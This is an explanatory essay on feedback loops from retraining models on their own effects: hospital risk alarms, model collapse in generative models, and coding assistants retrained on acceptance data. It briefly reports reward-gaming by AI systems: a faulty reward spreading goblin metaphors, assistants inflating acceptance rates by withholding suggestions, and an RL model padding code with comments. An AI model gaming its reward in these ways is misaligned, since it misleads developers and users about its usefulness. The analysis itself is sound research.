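Suppose a group of patients has a 40 percent risk of death without treatment and 10 percent with it. An alarm sounds when the model predicts a risk above 20 percent, and doctors then treat the whole group. The first model trains on a year of records from before the alarm existed, so it predicts 40 percent. Doctors treat the group and deaths fall to 10 percent. If the hospital retrains on only the latest year, the next model predicts 10 percent and the alarm stops. Without treatment, deaths return to 40 percent, and the next retraining restores the alarm.

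The table compares this with retraining on all years pooled, for equal numbers of patients each year.

| Year | Prediction, latest year only | Deaths | Prediction, all years pooled | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

When the model retrains on only the latest year, there is no fixed point, because a prediction above 20 percent leads to 10 percent deaths and any other prediction leads to 40 percent. Pooling the years makes the predictions settle towards 20 percent, but the group still goes untreated every third year. Deaths then average 20 percent, compared with 25 percent when only the latest year is used. A longer history delays the problem. With ten years of records from before the alarm, the alarm would first stop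 in its 21st year, when few people would connect the failure with the model's early success.

Doctors may also respond gradually, treating more patients as the score rises. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves that each kind of patient then has exactly one fixed point. Retraining can settle there or end up alternating between two values, depending on how steeply the risk falls as the score rises. Influence strength is negative here, as with the navigation app. If the share of the group that doctors treat is twice the predicted risk, the predictions run 40, 16, 30, 22 and settle at 25 percent. The score is then accurate, but half the group goes without a treatment that would save 30 in every 100 of them. If the share is four times the predicted risk, capped at the whole group, the predictions alternate between 10 and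 28 percent.

Liley and colleagues also show that a better-fitting method can have worse observed performance once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital might reject an improved model. Their analysis assumes new patients in every round and no lasting effects from earlier treatment.

### Predictions that come true because doctors withhold care

Doctors sometimes reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook because it is scarce or hard on the patient. A prediction of a poor outcome can then cause that outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a mortality model whose predictions of high risk lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care.

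*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy for end-stage cancer only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest, to spare the others side effects. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients would have benefited from the treatment.

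Suppose there are equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 percent survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive with treatment and 20 percent without. A new policy of withholding treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours lowers overall survival from 50 to 40 percent. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy widens the survival gap between the two groups. AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half.

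Retraining does not correct this. It lowers the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours from 40 to 20 percent, which matches the new outcomes and makes treatment look even less worthwhile. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they cannot be used to tell patients whom radiation would help from those whom nothing would help.

In this simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means:

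| Patients the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

In their numerical experiments, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

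Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is more informative. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the first model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but 20 percent did, so a calibration check would detect the change. The successful alarm also fails this check, because it predicted that 40 percent of patients would die and 10 percent did. Retraining fits the predictions to the new outcomes, which removes both warnings.

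A hospital therefore has to monitor whether patients do better, as well as whether predictions are accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

Two groups of researchers simulated retraining on real patient records, with opposite assumptions about how predictions change outcomes.

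In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated self-fulfilling predictions with 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. About 10 percent of the patients had died. When the model wrongly predicted death for a survivor, the simulation changed the record to a death, as if doctors had trusted the prediction and withheld curative care. The model then retrained on the altered records.

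The false positive rate, the share of true survivors whom the model flags, started at 20 percent and kept rising. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. The threshold moved because the simulation reset it after each round to flag 20 percent of recorded survivors, and some survivors the model had wrongly flagged were recorded as deaths.

The damage depended on how the model was retrained. It was worst when the model took a single learning step on only the newest records, and refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. The damage grew more slowly when retraining used all the earlier data, including the original training set, or when doctors accepted only some of the predictions. A model that was never retrained did better than one retrained on altered records, but worse than one retrained on clean records.

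Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Among 1,000 patients, the first model would flag 180 of the 900 survivors, and if clinicians fully trusted the model, the simulation would change the outcomes of all 180 to death. Recorded mortality would rise from 10 to 28 percent in one round, which a real hospital would surely notice.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the self-negating case with data from 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston. When the model correctly predicted a death, the simulation sometimes treated the death as prevented and changed the patient's record to survival. They divided the data into ten periods and retrained the model after each, keeping the alarm threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of deaths.

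Even when only 5 percent of correct alarms prevented a death, one retraining lowered the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of survivors it does not flag, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The later journal version by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, reports relative losses of specificity of 9 to 39 percent, the largest being the fall from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance roughly stabilized after two or three rounds of retraining.

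Part of the loss in specificity may come from simulated neglect rather than from prevented deaths. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell by 20 percent when 5 percent of correct alarms prevented a death, and by only 31 percent when half of them did. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed 1 percent of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared into deaths. If a tenth of patients die, that adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as are prevented at the 5 percent setting. The added deaths are all among patients who looked safe, so a model that must catch 90 percent of deaths has to flag many more people. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include it.

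They also tested how one model can spoil the data for another. The first model predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. They then trained a new mortality model on records from the period when the kidney model was in use. Using the kidney model prevented 18 of the 1,074 deaths in those records at the 5 percent setting and 185 at the 50 percent setting. The new model's specificity was 0.63 without the kidney model, 0.58 at the 5 percent setting and 0.54 at the 50 percent setting. Neither model had retrained on its own results, so a hospital that audited each model separately could miss this effect.

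In a third test, both models ran at once, without retraining. The simulation assumed that when doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other predictions for that patient became invalid. When doctors acted on 10 percent of correct alarms, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid. At 75 percent, 5,841 did, and the share of kidney predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33. The simulation probably overstates how many predictions become invalid, since many treatments would leave the other prediction roughly right.

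### Evidence from working hospitals

Evidence from real hospitals is harder to interpret. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such feedback loops as "not yet observed in healthcare". Hospital records do contain the underlying problem, but doctors' decisions, rather than a model's, shape the data. Adam and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The usual explanation is that doctors treated those patients more intensively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the care that lowered these patients' risk.

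Deployed models can also fail for reasons other than feedback loops. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. That change came from outside the model, so it is not evidence of a feedback loop.

The main obstacle is that records often do not show whether a doctor acted on a prediction. If a flagged patient survives, the alarm may have been false, or it may have prompted treatment that saved the patient's life. Without that information, a fall in measured accuracy could reflect either false alarms or successful treatment. Research on retraining is also limited. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining and that it gives more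 credit for building new models than for maintaining old ones.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. They illustrate their results with data on job training, not medicine.

### Predicting the risk without treatment

The alarm fails because the retrained model predicts the wrong quantity. It estimates how many patients die under current care, while doctors deciding whether to treat need the untreated risk:

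untreated risk = P(death if doctors withhold the treatment, given the patient's features)

Suppose doctors treat 900 of 1,000 high-risk patients and miss the other 100. About 90 treated and 40 untreated patients die, so the overall death rate is 13 percent, and a model retrained on all 1,000 outcomes stops flagging such patients. If the records show who received the treatment, a model can estimate the risk without treatment from the untreated patients alone and correctly predict 40 percent.

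This calculation assumes that untreated patients are comparable with treated patients who have similar records. Suppose doctors instead left untreated 100 patients who looked healthier in ways the database does not capture, and whose untreated risk was only 20 percent. The estimate would be 20 percent and the alarm would stop, although the untreated risk of the other 900 is about 42 percent. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind, and it has none of the kind the model flags if doctors treat everyone flagged. An adaptive controller that holds its target perfectly similarly gets no informative data.

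Vaid and colleagues tried a simpler version, adding a column that showed whether doctors had acted on a prediction. The models relied on it too heavily and performed worse on later patients. Removing patients whose care the model had changed also only partly corrected the problem. Removal worked much better in the simulation by Adam and colleagues, where leaving out every flagged patient came closest to removing exactly the false records. However, their original training set contained clean examples of patients who had died. A hospital that retrained only on new data would have no examples of the flagged group left.

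To decide on radiotherapy, doctors need to know a patient's risk both with and without it, because the patients with the worst outlook may or may not benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the risk under each option.

It is also not enough to let a model account for its own influence and then maximise accuracy. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that models could become dramatically more accurate by accounting for their own predictions, but warns that they might then prescribe too much or too little care. For example, if a group's risk of death is 95 percent untreated and 50 percent treated, forecasts are far more accurate when nobody is treated.

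Modelling the untreated risk has the ethical advantage of not requiring an experiment on patients. But if the untreated patients are not comparable to the treated ones, the risk estimate is wrong for everyone with the same features, and the error cannot be detected from the records. Vaid and colleagues also note that hospitals would have to stop using a model until they could record when doctors act on it. Until then, patients would lose any benefit from its alarms.

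### Withholding the score from some patients

To make the comparison fair, a hospital can hold out a small random share of patients. It calculates no risk score for them, doctors treat them using their ordinary judgement, and the next model trains only on them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, stress that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for this holdout, because doctors did not choose them at random. The method also assumes that the score has not changed how doctors treat the holdout patients. If doctors have learned from past alarms which symptoms are dangerous, the holdout no longer shows what care was like without the model.

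A smaller holdout puts fewer patients at risk but makes the estimated death rate less reliable. Suppose the group in the alarm example has 1,000 patients a year, and doctors would not treat them without an alarm. Holding out 50 would lead to about 15 additional deaths a year. Holding out 10 would lead to about three, but there would be a one-in-six chance that two or fewer of the 10 died. The estimate would then be 20 percent or lower, and the alarm would stop for the whole group the next year, leading to about 300 additional deaths. With 50, the chance of this error is well below 1 percent.

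Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout policy grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With a thousand times as many patients, the total cost would be about a hundred times as high, and the cost per patient a tenth as high. By contrast, the cost of a score with a lasting error grows in proportion to N. The researchers conclude that refusing to consider a holdout can be the less ethical choice, because a holdout limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to a few patients instead of spreading it over everyone.

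Even if a holdout benefits patients overall, the patients in it are put at a disadvantage for the sake of others. A holdout is easier to accept for a score with modest benefits than for an alarm that prevents three deaths in every ten patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, for which a score helps doctors decide who should get aspirin. Women in the holdout would still receive the best care available without the score, but doctors would allocate the aspirin less accurately. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised predictions at all, because two similar patients might get different advice.

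### Leaving the model unchanged

In the alarm example, never retraining is the safest choice as long as the untreated risk and the effect of the treatment stay the same. The first model keeps predicting 40 percent, doctors keep treating the group, and no patient has to go without the alarm. But if another group's untreated risk rises from 15 to 40 percent, the old model will not flag it, so never retraining can harm patients whose risks have changed since the model was built.

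*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* estimates how much performance a model loses as it ages without retraining. The model was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested on data from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so the more frequent updates brought no further gain. The model that was not retrained deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. The gain of 0.018 from retraining every six months is much smaller than the fall of 0.08 that Vaid and colleagues simulated after one retraining on altered records, but the models in the two studies predicted different outcomes in different patients.

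A model that is not retrained will also look increasingly wrong if it helps prevent deaths. It predicts that 40 percent of the group will die, but year after year only 10 percent do. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it, and the death rate would return to 40 percent.

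## Generative models trained on their own output

Text and images from a generative model can become training data for later models as they are, whereas a hospital alarm changes the medical records only if a doctor acts on it. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety that can follow over several generations of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to those data and usually varies much less. The researchers name three causes: models that cannot represent the data exactly, imperfect training, and finite samples, which are enough on their own to cause collapse.

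### How rare words and variety disappear

Suppose a language model gives a certain word its correct probability of 0.001 and then generates 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each new model trains only on 1,000 words generated by the previous one and sets each probability to the observed frequency, a missing word gets a probability of zero and never returns, so repeating the process long enough leaves only one word. After ten rounds, the original word is gone in about 84 percent of runs. In the other 16 percent, it is on average about six times too common, because its average frequency across all runs stays at 0.001.

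A measured quantity loses variety in a similar way. Suppose a program fits a normal distribution to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, and repeats. The standard maximum-likelihood formula divides the sum of squared deviations by 100. This underestimates the variance by 1 percent on average, because the deviations are measured from the sample's own mean rather than the true mean. After 100 rounds, the average variance is about 37 percent of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

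Dividing by 99 removes this bias but does not prevent collapse. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but the variance in any one run still tends to zero, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75 percent of its starting value. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 36 percent of its starting variance, and a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, since developers cannot afford to repeat the sequence of models many times.

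With more data, both processes are very slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the number of rounds needed to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. A word with 1,000 occurrences has a better than 99.99 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds. For the normal distribution, drawing a million samples per round instead of 100 would stretch the same decline from 100 rounds to about a million. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a similar calculation that total collapse poses "virtually no present threat", if one takes such a simple model at face value, although rare words would still disappear long before total collapse.

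### The experiments that raised the alarm

In experiments with neural networks, damage appeared much sooner. Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. That model generated a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and so on. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round included a random 10 percent of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

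The models generated their text by beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random. This favours common phrases even without sampling error, so it probably sped up the loss of variety. The text also contained many repetitions, but penalizing repetition made later models worse.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained an image-generating network on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each later network only on images from the one before. Within five generations the faces became less realistic and less varied, and a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation. The pattern may come from the network's architecture, in which case every round would add it again, however many training images were used.

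In practice, people often keep only the best-looking images. When Alemohammad and colleagues adjusted their generators to favour quality over variety, the images stayed realistic but variety fell faster. In their version of the normal distribution example, this selection multiplies the variance by a fixed factor in each round. With a factor of 0.8, ten rounds remove 89 percent of the variance regardless of the sample size, whereas sampling error alone would remove only about 10 percent with 100 numbers per round. Calculations that show little loss of variance for large datasets therefore do not apply if developers or users select the output.

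### Replacing old data or adding to them

Most of these experiments discarded the data generated in earlier rounds. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real training sets accumulate data instead. Meta's training set, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third.

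Researchers trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, the error on stories like the originals rose each round. When they instead added the output to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. A model that generates molecule shapes gave a similar result.

For linear regression they could prove why. If the first model, trained on real data, has an error of c, then the error after n rounds is

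replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the training set, so its random noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, the training set grows just as fast but contains only output from the latest model.

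| Round | Replacing | Growing set, all from the latest model | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More data slow the growth of the error, but it still has no upper limit unless the older data are kept. Keeping them resembles the urn model of policing, where old balls stay in the urn, so neither colour can disappear. However, the accumulated training set becomes expensive to use. By round 100 it is 100 times its original size, and only 1 percent of it is real data.

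Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested it on 200,000 pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Alemohammad and colleagues found that their face generators also got worse when trained on all the original photographs plus a growing pool of generated ones. These experiments ran for too few rounds to show whether the error would level off, and the proof covers only linear regression.

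Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data. A model whose error rose by 60 percent and then leveled off would not have collapsed by the first definition, but its users might still find it much worse.

### Adding real data in every round

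Developers can also add new human-made data each time. Hardt analyses a language model that retrains on a mixture with a generated share of λ:

next model = (1 − λ) × real distribution + λ × current model

As in the recursion for watch time, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a constant. Here the constant is λ and the fixed point is the real distribution. If 10 percent of the data are real, λ is 0.9, and the influence of the starting model falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, after 20 rounds.

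The starting model's influence can fade to nothing even if the share of real data shrinks over time, provided it does not shrink too fast. The influence disappears with real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains permanently with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

Keeping all the old data makes this correction much slower. Suppose the first training set is as large as each later addition, and 10 percent of every addition is real. After 20 rounds, about 77 percent of the starting model's error remains, compared with 12 percent when each round uses only new data. Accumulation helped in the regression example because the first dataset was real and the only problem was random noise, which old data help average out. But keeping old data also preserves any systematic error in them.

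Hardt's result assumes unlimited training data. Under its formula, a model trained only on generated data does not change, so the formula cannot account for the loss of the rare word. If 100 of the 1,000 training words in each round are real, the word can return, because about one round in ten brings in a real example of it. Its long-run average frequency is correct, as the formula predicts, but it is missing from the training set in about two thirds of rounds, compared with 37 percent if all the data were real.

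Alemohammad and colleagues also found that with fresh real data in each round, the final error depended on the amounts of real and generated data but not on the first model. A modest amount of generated data could help, because it carried over information from real data in earlier rounds. Beyond a certain amount, generated data sampled for quality at the expense of variety made the models worse.

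The formula also assumes that every context, meaning the text before the word to be predicted, keeps appearing in the data. If people stop discussing the repair of an old tractor online because they ask a chatbot instead, new web text may contain no human answers on the subject, even if most of the text is human-written. A 10 percent share of real data overall would then not correct the model's errors about the tractor.

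### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Generated text can also mislead a model when no information has been lost from the training data. A doctor's note that says "prescribed penicillin" is evidence that the patient is not allergic to it, because the doctor would have checked. The same words are not evidence of anything about the patient if they were written by a language model without access to the allergy record, but a model trained on doctors' notes will tend to continue the note as if somebody had ruled out an allergy.

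*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half.

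The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which statisticians write with the symbol "do":

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

In the recordings, the location of the prize determined which box the expert opened, so the expert's choice reveals the location. When the model chooses at random, its choice gives no information about the location, so the probability it assigns to each location must stay the same as before the choice. What the model finds in the box is still evidence, so it can learn from the results of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

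When a model mistakes its own choices for evidence, the error grows over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model that imitates an expert who knows which of several slot machines pays best. When the model counted its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a worse machine. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

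The same problem arises when a model's text ends up in the web pages used to train its successor. The successor learns from this text as if informed people had written it, which reinforces the first model's biases. A larger sample would slow the loss of rare words, but it would not fix this error, which comes from mistaking the source of the text. The effect is small if the surrounding text already contains the relevant facts. In the medical example, a model given the allergy record does not need to infer anything from the prescription.

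Correct training requires knowing which words a model wrote. It also requires an expert who can say what the right action would have been at each point the model reaches. Recordings of experts are not enough on their own, because they do not show what an expert would have done after the model made a different choice.

### Signs of collapse in later work

Most of the direct evidence still comes from small models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) bases its single-model experiment on one by Shumailov and colleagues. It notes that researchers have no general definition of collapse, and cites work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

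*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. A simple average shows how this is possible. If one example in 1,000 is too high by one unit, the average is too high by 0.001, however many examples there are. Random error shrinks as the dataset grows, and if the examples have a typical spread of one unit, it falls to about 0.001 at a million examples. Beyond that point, more data of the same kind hardly help. Such a plateau is a much milder problem than the nonsense about jackrabbits. The result also depends on the generated data being systematically wrong.

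Generated data can also be useful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their "real" data, and small models trained on those stories can write simple, coherent English. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners can settle on a more structured dataset instead of degrading. However, its networks are much simpler than a language model, and a well-structured dataset may still be inaccurate.

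OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality setting that accidentally favoured such metaphors. The setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings.

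This began with the faulty reward and made a rare word common, so it was not collapse in the sense of losing rare cases. It shows that a quirk in one part of a product can spread through training to the rest. Mentions of goblins are also easy to notice and count, whereas users would hardly notice that a word had stopped appearing.

### Filtering generated text

According to *OpenAI Explains the Origin of Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's remedy included correcting the reward and filtering creature-related examples out of the training data. Engineers could filter out these examples because they knew which words to look for, but filtering out generated text in general requires a way to recognize it.

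Even an imperfect detector could help a great deal. Suppose a collection has 100 human-written documents and 900 generated ones, and a detector removes 90 percent of the generated documents and 5 percent of the human-written ones. That leaves 95 human-written and 90 generated documents, so the human-written share rises from 10 to 51 percent. In Hardt's formula, the starting model's influence would fall to about 12 percent after three rounds instead of after 20 rounds.

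The benefit depends on which five human documents the detector removes. If they are the only five in a dialect, the filter removes that dialect from the real data, and adding fresh data through the same filter will not restore it. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that detectors may discard authentic but rare language while letting generated text through. It adds that languages with little human-written text are the most exposed, because generated text can more easily outnumber it. For these languages, a detector's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the filter is safe to use.

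Watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator adds to its output, would make generated data easier to detect if developers adopted them widely. But Alemohammad and colleagues warn that models trained on watermarked output could amplify the pattern, as happened with the cross-hatching on the faces. Filtering by quality does not solve the problem either, because keeping only the most polished examples speeds up the loss of variety.

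## Coding assistants retrained on users' reactions

When programmers accept or reject a coding assistant's suggestions, they leave a record of whether they found them useful. Text from a chatbot can reach the next model's training data without such a record. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used programmers' reactions to retrain two of its models several times a day. This retraining works only to the extent that the reactions reflect how useful the code is.

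### Tab and its two-hour cycle

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

An assistant can hide poor suggestions with a separate filter that predicts whether the user will accept them. Cursor instead trains Tab itself to stay silent when a suggestion would probably fail. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward. In the simplified version that Cursor describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

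0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises the reward shows every suggestion above that threshold and no others. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

The training method, a policy gradient, lets the model vary its output at random, then makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The calculation needs on-policy data, which is data produced by the current version. Suppose the old version showed a certain kind of suggestion in half of the relevant cases and the new version shows it in a tenth. The old logs then contain five times as many of those suggestions as the new version would show. Cursor therefore collects fresh data after every update. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5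 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

The engineers want data that depend on the current model because they want to know how users respond to it. But if the reward scores each suggestion separately, as in the simplified version, it covers only the immediate response. A gradual change in programmers' habits would then alter the data but not be counted as an effect of the model.

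Cursor says that the resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. Assuming equal use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30 percent, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. The new model would show 79, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49. This helps anyone who finds wrong suggestions distracting, but it doesn't mean that the model writes more of their code. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error for its figures.

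### What acceptance measures

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Suppose it has 100 opportunities to make one. In 40 of them, its suggestion is 10 characters long and has a 60 percent chance of being accepted. In the other 60, its suggestion is 60 characters long and has a 20 percent chance. The table uses Cursor's simplified reward.

| | Shows both kinds | Shows only short ones |
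|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 40 |
| Suggestions accepted | 36 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate | 36% | 60% |
| Total reward | 11 | 14 |
| Characters accepted | 960 | 240 |

Hiding the long suggestions improves both the rate and the reward, but removes three quarters of the accepted code. Programmers may still be better off, depending on how much time they would lose reading the 48 long suggestions they reject. A reward that accounts for length, as Cursor's real one does, could favour showing both short and long suggestions.

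Competitors have reported the same problem. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* points out that a model could reach a very high acceptance rate by making one obvious suggestion an hour. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of accepted code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with its assistant Copilot, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the file. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

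*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, of a filter that hides suggestions users are likely to reject. In all three programming languages tested, acceptance rates rose, by 33 to 48 percent, but the share of code that came from completions fell, by 10 to 14 percent. Each test had fewer than 300 users, and none of the declines in that share was statistically significant.

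Users can also delete or rewrite code after accepting it, which is why *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the initial acceptance rate misleading. It counts a suggestion as strongly accepted only if the user changes less than half of it, and 49.1 percent of suggestions met that standard.

Whether programmers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing, such as thinking or checking code, when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. A model predicting acceptance from the ordinary logs was right 62 percent of the time, and 84 percent with the labels added. A rejected suggestion may therefore have been good code shown at a bad moment. Programmers' overall impressions are not a reliable substitute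 for acceptance data, since de Moor and colleagues cite an evaluation in which experienced developers felt about 20 percent more productive with AI but were about 20 percent less productive.

### Suggestions that users never see

A hidden suggestion produces neither an acceptance nor a rejection, which is another case of selective recording. Tab's random variation helps, because the model will occasionally show something it usually withholds. Suppose it shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability q. In the simplest policy-gradient calculation, the average push towards showing it more often is

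q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

If q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, this push is about 250 times weaker. If programmers' needs changed and they would now welcome the suggestion, the model would adjust very slowly. Cursor's high volume of requests partly makes up for this. A situation that arises in one request in a thousand comes up 400,000 times a day, so the model would still show the suggestion about 400 times a day. In a rarely used programming language, it might not show the suggestion at all.

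JetBrains faces the same difficulty with its separate filters. De Moor and colleagues explain that the company has to switch off the existing filter to train a new one, because otherwise the labels come only from suggestions that the old filter let through. Switching it off noticeably worsens the product, so they had much less data for training these filters. A random holdout would limit the harm by showing unfiltered suggestions to only a small share of users.

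The completions an assistant shows also affect what users do next. In a larger JetBrains trial with about 3,500 users, another model blocked around 20 percent of requests before the assistant generated anything, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent. Skipping one completion affects when the next request comes, so the company could not predict this reduction from old logs.

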